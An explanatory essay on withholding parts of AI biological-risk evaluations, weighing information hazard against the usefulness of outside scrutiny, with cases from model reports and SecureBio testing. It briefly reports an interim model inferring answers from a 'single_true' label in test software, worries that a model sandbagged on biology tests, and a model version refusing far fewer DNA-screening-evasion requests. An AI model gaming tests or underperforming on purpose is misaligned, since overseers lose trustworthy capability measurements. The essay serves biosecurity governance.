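# How long to withhold AI biological-risk evaluations when the hazard outlasts the findings' usefulness

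## What an AI biological-risk evaluation contains and why parts of it are withheld

An AI biological-risk evaluation (AI-bio evaluation) tests whether an AI model could help someone cause biological harm. AI developers run these tests on their own models before release. Non-profits such as SecureBio and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also run them as outside evaluators. The developer summarises the results in a model report, also known as a system card, and usually leaves out part of the record. Some of the omitted material could help an attacker, and some stays private for other reasons. A reader who cannot see the record may be unable to tell whether the published result is right.

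OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reported that the company's new flagship model scored 61.6% on World-Class Biology, a SecureBio test of highly specialised knowledge, compared with 67.6% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI corrected Astra's score to 59.2% on 30 October, 57 days later. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the original score came from a run with web search switched on, while the comparison models had run without it. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for its next flagship, 18 days after the correction.

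That mistake was minor and easy to correct. An outsider can find it from one line about search settings, which is no use to an attacker. But if the mistake had been in the answer key of a test about fixing failed virology experiments, an outsider would need the questions and the key to find it, and a correct key is also working laboratory advice.

### The kinds of test and the decisions that rest on them

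A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, usually marked by software. The result is a percentage that can be compared across models and over time. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They considered SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test the most informative benchmark. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on its questions in their own sub-fields, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). A low score on a hard benchmark is reassuring, but a high score is difficult to interpret because written questions leave out much of what makes laboratory work hard.

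In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model, follow up on its answers and judge how much a malicious user would gain. This produces transcripts and an expert opinion, which can differ from a test score. For example, one of Astra's answers was the first SecureBio had seen earn full marks on its test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, but SecureBio's experts still doubted that the approach would work reliably in practice.

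A human uplift trial compares how well people perform a task with the model and how well others perform it with only ordinary resources, such as the internet. It comes closest to measuring how much the model would help a real attacker, but it is slow and expensive. Ho and Berg point out that a trial exaggerates the model's help if the task is too simple or the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, and understates it if participants have less time and less determination than a real attacker.

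Developers use these evaluations to decide whether and to whom they release a model, what safeguards to put on it, and what risk level to declare. They can change safeguards quickly in response to a finding. SecureBio received an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and found that, with the separate biological filters switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests on the DNA-screening test, where earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported preliminary findings four days later, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request. With its full safeguards on, the model had refused throughout. OpenAI released it on 17 November. Developers may also raise the declared risk level because they are uncertain about what a model can do. Anthropic applied stricter protections to its Claude Opus 4 model as a precaution, because rising scores meant it could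 no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons.

### One record, part by part

OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, for example, tests whether a model can find and correct mistakes in laboratory procedures that depend on hands-on experience. PhD scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves, altering several steps in any that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions on each protocol, 156 in all. Twelve independent PhD experts provided the human baseline, and OpenAI set its threshold at the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%. Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% after an adjustment for refusals.

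If all twelve experts answered the same questions, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, so the threshold depends on how a few people did. A reader can raise this objection without seeing any of the questions, but would need to see more of the record to raise others.

| Part of the record | Hazardous? | What an outsider could find with it |
|---|---|---|
| Research question | No | A test that measures something other than the stated risk |
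| Threat model (who the attacker is and what help they need) | Yes in full, rarely in outline | A test aimed at the wrong attacker or the wrong obstacle |
| Test items and answers | Often | Wrong answers in the key, ambiguous questions, giveaway clues |
| Model transcripts | In part | Lucky guesses, leaked answers, misgraded replies |
| Elicitation settings (tools, reasoning budget, number of attempts, safeguards on or off) | Mostly not, though some techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities are | Unequal comparisons, half-hearted testing |
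| Grading rules | The formula is not, a detailed marking rubric can be | Results that depend on how refusals count |
| Scores | Rarely | Slips of arithmetic, results out of line with similar models |
| Human baseline | No | Too few experts, or the wrong ones |
| Risk judgement | Rarely | A conclusion that the scores do not support |

The middle column broadly follows the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which sorts much of this material by who may see it. The Forum is an industry body of AI developers. The right-hand column is an inference from cases like those in this section, and evaluators could reasonably dispute some of its entries.

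A model's score depends partly on how the evaluation counts refusals. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 20, it scores 50% when refusals count as failures. SecureBio excludes refused questions, which gives 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. OpenAI also calculates a figure that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to allow for ability that safety training may hide, and that gives 70%. The choice can determine whether a model reaches a risk threshold. GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of Astra for biologists that OpenAI supplies only to organisations it approves, scored 78.3% on a test of biological-risk knowledge without credit for refusals and 85.0% with it. Infobae reported that the threshold for "High" capability, one level below the maximum, was 80%. Evaluators can state which formula they used in one sentence, without disclosing any biology.

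Ho and Berg examined Anthropic's uplift trial for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic set its threshold for serious concern at five times the score of people with only the internet. They scored 25%, which puts the threshold at 125%. That may make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic published neither the range of possible scores nor the rubric. The rubric might well describe dangerous steps, which would be a reason to withhold it. But the range could hardly help anyone build a weapon, and without it nobody outside Anthropic can interpret the threshold.

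Transcripts are the most awkward part to handle because they contain both hazardous content and the best evidence of error. OpenAI retired a protein-binding test after reading its transcripts. Each problem offered five candidates with exactly one right answer, and the model was not supposed to know how many were right. Some interim versions of the model inferred the number from a label in the test software that included the phrase "single_true", which a table of scores would not have revealed. Transcripts also added to the findings of a laboratory uplift trial that the organisation Active Site ran in 2025, in which AI models gave novices little or no measurable advantage. SecureBio and RAND researchers went back to the participants' transcripts and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, according to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. A natural explanation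 for the trial's result is that novices lack practical skill that no chatbot can supply, but if bad advice was part of the cause, a better model could help novices more than the original result suggests.

### Four reasons to withhold, with four different lifespans

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from RAND's Meselson Center that has not been peer reviewed, reserves the label "of concern" for information that someone could use to cause broad harm with little or no modification. Its historical example is al-Qaeda's deputy leader, who began an unsuccessful biological weapons programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications. The risk of misuse is a reason to withhold information for as long as publishing it would add to what an attacker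 can already get, which may be decades.

An attention hazard is the danger of pointing people towards a possibility, even without giving them usable detail. For instance, the Frontier Model Forum advises against drawing undue attention to a model that is both good at producing harmful information and poorly protected. This reason for withholding findings weakens once the possibility is widely known or the developer has fixed the model, so it will often end well before an information hazard does.

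Commercial secrecy covers material such as training data and proprietary datasets. It lasts as long as a competitor could profit from the material, a period that doesn't depend on the biology. Under its published principles, SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information for redaction but does not let them remove results because they are unfavourable. It also promises to say whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

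Evaluators also withhold parts of a test so that they can reuse it. Once questions are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and later scores mean little. SecureBio therefore shares some tasks with nobody, plants marker text to detect leaks, and does not give developers the solutions to its private tests. Content can need this protection even if it is not dangerous. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's Bio-Probe, which uses 21 experimental results that seven academics have not yet published. The model must predict which hypotheses the experiments support. A test no longer needs this protection once the evaluator retires it, which OpenAI is already considering for TroubleshootingBench. Retiring that test would remove one reason for keeping its protocols private, but any information hazard in them would remain.

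In practice, the reasons for withholding are hard to tell apart. Ho and Berg suspected that information hazards were not the only reason, since developers also left out harmless details such as who had done the red-teaming, and they noted that a developer has some incentive to under-report. Reviewers acting in good faith also disagree about what to withhold. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans of the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience described the review of a paper on weaknesses in DNA screening. Opinions ranged widely, and the most cautious reviewers tended to have outsized influence because information was removed until everyone was satisfied. No one could settle the disagreement by experiment, because that would have meant making the proteins to see whether they were dangerous.

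An evaluator can at least record why each item is withheld. If the report says only that material is "withheld for safety", everything can stay withheld for as long as the longest-lasting reason applies, including settings and formulas that were never dangerous.

### Embargo, release trigger and backstop date

An embargo is a period with a stated end during which the holder withholds specified content from the public. A release trigger is the date or event that ends the embargo, such as the repair of a weakness. A backstop date is the latest date by which the holder must release the content or justify withholding it for longer. The backstop matters most when the trigger is an event, since the event may never happen.

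By these definitions, much current withholding is not an embargo. SecureBio's principles give grounds for redaction but no date on which a redaction lapses. The Frontier Model Forum comes closer, suggesting that details of a specific model vulnerability may circulate more widely after a fix or after a preset time, such as 12 months. This provides an event and a date but no backstop, because it permits release without requiring anyone to release anything or explain a further delay.

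### Errors that understate risk and errors that overstate it

An evaluation understates risk when the model can do more than the result suggests. The testers may have had too little time (SecureBio had one week of pre-release access to GPT-5.5, in April 2026), or refusals may have hidden what the model can do. The model may also have detected the test and performed below its ability. thezvi raised this worry in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* when that model's scores on some biological tests fell slightly. A dangerous model may then be in public use with weak safeguards. The harm builds up for as long as people can use the model, and could be catastrophic.

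Errors that overstate risk come from leaked answers, tasks that are too easy, or an advantage such as the web search in Astra's case. The harm they cause is less dramatic but much more likely, because a developer may respond by tightening its filters, and legitimate researchers then lose a useful tool. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tests for this loss with 144 harmless prompts, some of them close to risky topics, that a model should always answer. The company EvolutionaryScale gave an example of such a loss at the National Academies workshop. It had left millions of viral sequences out of the training data for its protein model ESM-3 as a precaution, and the model became worse at some tasks that matter to people who study viruses or develop vaccines.

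A claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability needs the closest checking, because the worst outcome comes from understating the risk. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want more transparency for such claims than for admissions of danger. They have a good case, since a transcript of a model failing usually contains less that an attacker could use, although the answer key is just as sensitive. Yet OpenAI's published evidence that Astra fell short of the company's "Critical" level in biology includes three tests that outsiders cannot rerun, because they are built on unpublished experimental data. OpenAI drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 external experts to set the thresholds for those tests, and it acknowledges that setting them was difficult.

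## How long dangerous biological information stays dangerous

The usual argument for withholding laboratory detail indefinitely is that a procedure that works today will still work in thirty years, because the biology behind it stays the same. Nobody can take the procedure back after release, either. Most participants at the National Academies workshop recognised that sharing data or tools openly is effectively irreversible.

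The harm a protocol could do also depends on who can follow it, what materials they can buy and how well other people are protected, all of which change. Health services stopped routinely vaccinating against smallpox, for example, after the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. Tom Inglesby, then director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wrote that virtually no one today is immunised (Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*). The same instructions for recreating the virus would therefore be more dangerous now than in the 1970s. Other changes reduce the danger, so an evaluator can't use a protocol's durability alone to decide how long to withhold it.

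### Total danger and marginal hazard

The total danger of a text is the harm someone could do with its contents, wherever they found them. Its marginal hazard is the danger added by releasing it, given what an attacker could already obtain. Only the marginal hazard matters to a release decision, because it is the only part the decision can change.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group's yearly chance of carrying out an attack is 1.0 in 1,000 if an evaluator keeps a protocol private and 1.1 in 1,000 if the evaluator publishes it. The marginal hazard of publishing is 0.1 in 1,000 per year. Other defences have to deal with the rest of the risk, which exists either way. If a standard textbook already contains the protocol, the two chances are practically equal. Withholding it then adds practically no protection but still stops outsiders from finding errors in the test.

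A harmless-looking document can also have a high marginal hazard, depending on what else is in print when it is released. One participant at the National Academies workshop imagined a published study that shows how to get from A to B and a new one that shows how to get from B to C. A reviewer who looks only at the new study may see nothing wrong with it, even though the two studies together show how to get from A to C, which could be dangerous.

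How long information stays dangerous also depends on the attacker. In announcing a strategy against AI-enabled biological attacks, RAND (2026) distinguished lone individuals, who may be stopped by a lack of materials or information, from well-funded groups and states, which can often work around such barriers. A protocol may help an amateur a good deal but add nothing to a state programme with its own virologists. Anyone who estimates marginal hazard therefore has to specify the type of attacker.

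Whether information is "already public" is a matter of degree. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, early sceptics held that chatbots could tell an attacker nothing that a search engine could not. Jasper Götting of SecureBio saw a stark difference between asking one question to get all the information synthesised and hunting for the pieces alone and probably failing. The same reasoning applies to an answer key, because even if every fact in it is public, someone has already found the facts, checked them and put them in one place.

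### The horsepox dispute

Experts can read the same full text and still disagree about how much danger it adds. In January 2018 the journal *PLOS One* published a paper in which David Evans of the University of Alberta and his colleagues described synthesising the horsepox virus. Horsepox does not infect people, but it is closely related to smallpox, and Evans accepted that the method could be applied to smallpox.

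The publisher's dual-use committee unanimously supported publication, stating that the study provided no new information "specifically enabling" the creation of smallpox, because it relied on methods already used for other viruses. *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018), from the biodefence blog Pandora Report, quotes this statement and calls it misleading. The scientists had described how they overcame several obstacles that nobody had previously overcome for this family of viruses, and their solutions would also apply to smallpox.

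Inglesby likewise argued that the paper had reduced the uncertainties a group would face in trying to make smallpox. He cited Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist on the World Health Organization's smallpox research committee, who said the paper contained things he would not have known how to do. Inglesby acknowledged that other virologists saw no major technical advance, but he thought publishing the full details in a single manuscript was unwise even if they were right.

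Two of the scientists, Noyce and Evans (2018), replied in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that talented scientists did not need a blueprint, since they could extract the knowledge from earlier publications. They added that the work remained difficult, because methods sections leave out details familiar to experts and because it takes advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. The first argument, if correct, will stay correct, but the second holds only while the skills and facilities remain scarce.

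Much of the disagreement was about what counts as new. The committee considered whether the methods were new, while the critics considered whether the paper would save an attacker work. An evaluator would get different answers from these two standards. For example, the key to a troubleshooting test may contain only established laboratory knowledge, which would pass the committee's standard, but a struggling reader could still use it to find out which fix to try. The critics' standard seems better for release decisions, since a stuck attacker benefits from a solution whether or not it is original. But it needs a threshold, because almost any clear technical writing saves somebody work, and neither Inglesby nor Noyce and Evans proposed one.

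### What raises the hazard

The fall in the price of DNA is the easiest change to measure. Noyce and Evans reported in 2018 that the cost of gene synthesis had fallen about 250-fold in ten years, though their figure leaves out some of the labour and quality control that long pieces of DNA require. A much smaller laboratory may now be able to afford a protocol that once only a well-funded one could.

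Equipment is also becoming more capable. Participants at the National Academies workshop worried that combining language models, biological design software and automated laboratories might eventually let a lone actor skip much of the traditional bench work. Harvard's Belfer Center concludes that the need for laboratories, trained staff and specialised equipment is still a barrier to misuse, but a weakening one.

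AI assistance can make old information more dangerous without anyone publishing anything new. Some workshop participants pointed to material that reviewers had considered low-risk because it was obscure or hard to reach. Obscurity no longer protects that material once an AI system can find it and combine it with other scattered material. AI may also supply skill that the reader lacks. Steph Guerra, who led RAND's study, said that AI was lowering the technical, operational and motivational barriers to an attack. She also told Axios, for *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), that most of the dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. She was describing August 2026, but an embargo decision has to cover later years too.

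Better AI can raise or lower the marginal hazard of a release. Publishing a protocol becomes more dangerous if a model can coach a beginner through it, but adds less danger if the model can also write the protocol correctly. Which effect is larger will vary by item, depending on what freely available models already get right.

### What lowers the hazard

Vaccines and treatments reduce the harm an attacker can do with a given piece of information. Pandora Report noted that the United States signed a contract in 2017 for up to 132 million more doses of a newer and safer smallpox vaccine. But Inglesby pointed out that governments hold limited reserves, mostly concentrated in a few countries. Such a stockpile lowers the hazard for the people it can reach, so it is a weaker reason for releasing the information worldwide than the existence of a vaccine might suggest.

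DNA suppliers lower the hazard by checking customers and orders. Noyce and Evans wrote in 2018 that this process worked well. By 2025 the International Gene Synthesis Consortium had more than 40 member companies, but the checks were based on voluntary guidance. A pilot project with Microsoft also confirmed that AI tools could alter protein sequences enough to bypass some screening systems. The hazard can therefore rise again after screening has lowered it. It also tends to fall slowly. RAND's strategy has nine measures, including wider screening, safeguards for open models and faster outbreak response, and RAND cautions that some will take years to build and test.

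Independent publication reduces the hazard of releasing information much faster. Once someone else has released equivalent information, releasing it again adds almost no danger, although the total danger remains. No single holder can prevent others from publishing it. Several journals may reject a risky paper, as Inglesby observed, but only one has to accept it. The evaluator also can't control when this happens, and may not notice unless somebody is watching the literature.

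Open-weight models could have a similar effect. Anyone can download their internal parameters, so the developer cannot withdraw the models or enforce safeguards on every copy. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The average gap was 8 points on the organisation's capabilities index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

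That index measures general capability, not capability in biology, and the lag differs between fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6–7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and at about 7 months on a test of furniture assembly. In biology it could be longer, particularly if the developers of open models leave hazardous data out of training. It is reasonable for an evaluator to check after four months whether open models now give the withheld answers, but the passage of four months is weak evidence that they do.

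If an open model matched GPT-6.2 Astra's score of about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, it would still miss roughly two in five questions, and an attacker could learn those answers from the key. Without the key, a user would also not know which of the model's answers were correct. To determine whether the key still gives an attacker new information, an evaluator would have to check whether open models answer each question correctly and consistently.

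### Whether written instructions are enough

Some scholars of weapons programmes think biosecurity debates overrate written information. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that a protocol records only what its writers can put into words. It omits tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people acquire by doing the work, often without realising they have it. Some of this knowledge is held by a team rather than any one member, and tends to be lost when the team breaks up.

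Ouagrham-Gormley's main evidence comes from the Soviet weapons programme. Staff at a plant in Kazakhstan received extensive protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon that an institute in Russia had designed, and production still took five years. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the protocol to the new site took three more years of testing. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argues that secrecy adds to such difficulties because covert programmes have to limit what their own people share with each other.

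Ordinary scientists also have trouble reproducing results. In *Restricted science*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014) reported that the drug company Amgen had failed to reproduce 89% of the findings in 53 major cancer papers. They also interviewed a researcher at the J. Craig Venter Institute who performed a delicate procedure next to the institute's expert, using the same materials and, as far as he could tell, the same movements. She got about 2,000 successes and he got 20. They also cited Kathleen Vogel's work on a virus-synthesis laboratory in New York, where a postdoctoral researcher spent six years and then could not replicate his own work at his home laboratory in Belgium.

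If this argument is right, a text can become less useful even though its wording stays the same. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) took the argument furthest in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that if nuclear weapons design ceased and no new generation learned it from the old, the weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented. Building them again would be closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

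The comparison with biology only partly holds. Few people practise nuclear weapons design, but legitimate laboratories all over the world use general biological techniques every day. American universities alone award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, so those skills are not about to die out. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument applies better to the skills of producing an agent in quantity and turning it into a weapon, which have far fewer legitimate uses. According to Transformer, most AI-bio evaluations concentrate on the laboratory stage, where the skills are more common.

 

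The main reply is that AI tutoring may weaken the barrier. A model can give step-by-step instructions, answer questions and suggest what went wrong, which is part of what an experienced colleague does. Brent and McKelvey (2025) take the more worried side in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that beginners cannot tell good advice from bad, and that even perfect advice consists only of words. The Active Site trial fits her view, although better models could avoid the wrong advice found in its transcripts.

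The tacit-knowledge argument is therefore a good reason to think many protocols are less dangerous today than they look. It is a weaker reason to publish them, because release is permanent and AI tutoring can improve. Troubleshooting answers deserve particular caution because they contain some of the practical knowledge that ordinary methods sections leave out.

### Biosecurity Data Levels and regular reassessment

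If hazard can rise or fall, someone has to keep checking it. A proposal published in *Science* on 5 February 2026 includes such checks. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), the proposal would sort biological datasets into five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4, based on how far each could give AI models dangerous abilities.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by an overlapping group, sets out the levels. BDL-0 contains the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. BDL-1 covers data that could teach a model the general patterns of viruses infecting animals, plants and other complex organisms. BDL-2 and BDL-3 cover data on properties such as host range and transmissibility, and BDL-4 covers data on variants more dangerous than known natural ones. Controls accumulate from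 managed access at BDL-1 to pre-screening at BDL-4.

The companion paper's governance rules apply only to newly created data. Data already on the open web cannot be recalled, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). More than 100 researchers have endorsed data controls in general, though not these particular levels.

Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to revisit the details regularly, because AI and data collection are both advancing fast, but they don't say how often. Their data levels assume that models need data on what viruses do, as well as genetic sequences, to gain the most worrying abilities, and they admit this could be wrong. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach generalises, sequence data will become more hazardous than its present level implies, and restricting the other data will achieve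 less.

The proposal would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) objects that this exception would be hardest to use when it was most needed. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun emergency responses, so an expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

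Bloomfield and colleagues were writing about training data, but evaluators could reassess withheld test material in the same way. They can release withheld material after a review but can't retrieve it once it is published, which favours initial caution with the few items whose hazard might rise.

### Likely hazard paths for an evaluation record

The table shows how the marginal hazard of each part of an evaluation record is likely to change over time. "Lasting" means the hazard will probably persist for years without a clear end, and "negligible" means it is too small to justify withholding. These classifications are inferences from the evidence in this section, and a specialist who examined a particular item might well classify it differently.

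| Part of the record | Likely path | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research question | Negligible | It gives an attacker nothing to act on |
| Threat model, in outline | Negligible | Public discussions already describe attackers and obstacles in general terms |
| Threat model, in full | Lasting | It brings scattered judgements about an attacker's options into one place |
| Test items and answers on general knowledge | Falling | Publications and open-weight models come to supply the same answers |
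| Test items and answers on hands-on troubleshooting | Rising, until open models answer them reliably | Cheaper DNA and better AI tutoring let more people use the advice |
| Transcripts with correct hazardous answers | Falling | Later open models may give equivalent answers |
| Transcripts with wrong answers | Negligible, unless a grader has added corrections | Uncorrected mistakes mostly mislead an attacker |
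| Ordinary elicitation settings | Negligible | Tool access, number of attempts and reasoning budget contain no biology |
| Techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities | Falling if the developer can fix the weakness, lasting if it affects open-weight models | Nobody can repair every downloaded copy |
| Grading formula | Negligible | It is arithmetic |
| Detailed marking rubric | Lasting | It can describe the steps of a correct answer |
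| Scores | Negligible | They may draw attention to a poorly protected model, but only until the developer fixes it |
| Human baseline | Negligible | The number and qualifications of the participants help no attacker |
| Risk judgement | Negligible | The conclusion can omit the hazardous evidence behind it |

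## How long an evaluation's findings can still change a decision

Withholding part of an evaluation record does the most damage while someone could still act on a correction. Decision relevance is the extent to which correcting a finding could still change what someone does. It tends to fall in steps, because several decisions may rest on one finding and each closes at a different time. After a model is released, a correction can no longer change the decision to release it, but the developer can still change the safeguards while people use the model, and evaluators can still repair a test while they keep running it.

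Some corrections could not have changed much, whenever they were made. In October 2026, OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on World-Class Biology by 2.4 points, which is about two of the 96 questions that SecureBio says the test contains. Astra scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol both before and after the correction.

A developer may also have already made the decision because of a different risk. thezvi was not confident that GPT-6.2 Astra belonged below OpenAI's top "Critical" level in biology, but would have worried more if OpenAI had not already rated the model Critical in cybersecurity. Presumably the cybersecurity rating had led to stricter controls. Those controls are only partly reassuring, because a safeguard against hacking won't necessarily stop someone who asks about viruses.

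### From publication to a changed decision

Before public information can lead anyone to correct a decision, the developer has to publish a finding, outsiders have to examine it and find an error, and the developer or evaluator has to accept that it is an error.

OpenAI published its model reports for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the days it released the models, so public scrutiny came too late to affect either release decision. Even fast readers were too late. Turner, for example, was working through the biology pages of the GPT-6.2 report four days after it came out.

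Readers lose more time when a report omits details they need. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several reports with STREAM, a list of details that developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's report on its o3 model fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any one test, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 at most 11 of 23. Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways. An outsider who needs the missing details has to ask the developer, guess, or give up.

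OpenAI's change log for the GPT-6 Astra report gives some idea of how long the later stages take. OpenAI corrected its scores on HealthBench, a test about health questions, 19 days after publication because it had configured the test wrongly. The World-Class Biology correction took 57 days. The log doesn't include when anyone first noticed either mistake, so the time may have been spent finding the error, agreeing that it was one, or publishing the correction. Adding the date of the first complaint would separate the time taken to find the error from the time taken to confirm and correct it.

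Developers are probably slowest to accept a correction when the evidence for it is in the withheld part of the record. An outsider who suspects that an answer key is wrong can't prove it, and the developer, who could check, may have little reason to hurry. The developer could also lose money by accepting a correction that raises the declared risk.

The last stage gets harder after release, because the developer then has to take something away from customers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Despite this pressure, OpenAI had held back the previous version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope. The problem was unrelated to biology, but the case shows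 that a finding made before release can stop a launch.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before the public did and reported directly to the people who could change the model, so the route from its findings to a decision was shorter.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before or after release |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives access | 22 before |
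| 30 October | SecureBio delivers preliminary findings | 18 before |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated configurations | 11 before |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report | 4 before |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model | 0 |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes a summary | 15 after |

The preliminary findings included the drop in refusals described earlier. SecureBio considered this weakness important even though the separate filters compensated for it. Users may find ways past the filters, and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers, so the model's own refusals are a second line of protection.

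SecureBio found this problem because OpenAI had supplied several variants of the same model with different safeguards switched on. People using the released product could hardly have found it, since the filters would have hidden it. For a weakness like this, giving evaluators early access to the right variants matters more than publishing the findings early.

The timing of the interim report also mattered. If SecureBio had saved the finding for its final report, OpenAI would have had four days to produce a fix and let SecureBio retest it. If OpenAI had learned of the finding from the public summary, it could still have fixed the problem, but people would already have been using the weaker version for 15 days.

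The interim report may not have been the only cause of the change. According to thezvi, OpenAI also described in its model report adjusting how readily the model refuses high-risk requests, after noticing that the model had become easier to trick. OpenAI may already have been working on related problems. SecureBio's account establishes that the updated version arrived after its report and passed the same test.

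This was also an easy finding to act on. The evaluators could express it as a refusal rate, the remedy was obvious, and refusing those requests probably caused legitimate users little inconvenience. A finding that the model was much more capable than OpenAI believed would have raised harder questions, and 18 days might not have been enough to settle them.

The 15-day delay between the model's release and the public summary did little harm because OpenAI had already fixed the weakness. A similar delay would matter more if the finding still applied to the released model.

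### Seven weeks in the lead, and longer in use

Epoch AI calculated that between February 2024 and June 2026 the most capable AI model kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI took about a week longer than that to correct Astra's biology score.

That figure describes how long a finding applies to the best model available, but it is a poor estimate of how long people go on using the model. After a rival overtakes a model, customers may keep using it because they have built products around it or because it is cheaper than the new leader. Supersession, the replacement of a model by its developer's own successor, need not end its use either, because the model's retirement date and continued access to it are separate from its replacement.

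A developer can also sell the same model under another name. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's flagship for 75 days, until GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it. Eighteen days before the replacement, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind-6 for biologists. Infobae reports that this product had exactly the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, meaning the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. OpenAI had also used Astra to build dots, a line of always-on agents. An error about what Astra's weights can do would therefore affect these products too, though an error about its refusals might not affect GPT-Rosalind-6, because OpenAI had deliberately changed what that product would answer.

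A model that newer ones have overtaken can still be an attacker's best choice, because an attacker needs a model that is good enough and poorly protected. If a newer model is more capable and no better protected, an error about the older model matters less, because the attacker can use the newer one. Seven weeks is a reasonable guide to how long a result describes the frontier, but it is too soon for a developer to stop correcting safeguard errors.

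### How long different errors last

A wrong score for one model matters while people use that model, and sometimes afterwards, if the score serves as a baseline for the next one. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower than GPT-6 Astra on World-Class Biology. If nobody had corrected the older score, the fall would have looked 2.4 points larger. A reader who already suspected the new model of deliberately underperforming might have taken those extra points as further evidence, when a web-search setting had caused them.

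Finding a flaw in a test stays useful longer than a result for one model, because evaluators use the same test on one model after another. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. SecureBio reported a score of 52.0% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and later reported about 58% for GPT-6 Astra and 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If some questions give away their answers, all three scores are probably too high, and a correction made after GPT-5.5 was obsolete would still have been useful for the other two.

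SecureBio has produced a second version of this test, VCT-v2, which it describes as "more shortcut-resistant". A shortcut is a way of getting the right answer without the relevant knowledge, such as noticing that the correct options tend to be longer. The description implies that the first version, published in April 2025, was more open to shortcuts than SecureBio wanted. But SecureBio reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on both versions, so there is little sign that shortcuts inflated its result by much. That evidence comes from only one model, and the second version could be easier in some other way that offsets the loss of shortcuts. Running both versions still lets SecureBio relate the old results to the new ones. Holdout questions, which evaluators keep back from developers, can help catch a related problem.

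A misplaced risk threshold can last even longer, because a developer may keep it while replacing the models and the tests. In a hypothetical example, a developer sets its threshold at 80% when the danger begins at 72%, and its next three models score 70%, 74% and 78%. All three pass, though the last two should not. A reviewer who finds the mistake while examining the third model is too late to affect the second model's release, but can still affect the third model's safeguards and the whole assessment of the fourth.

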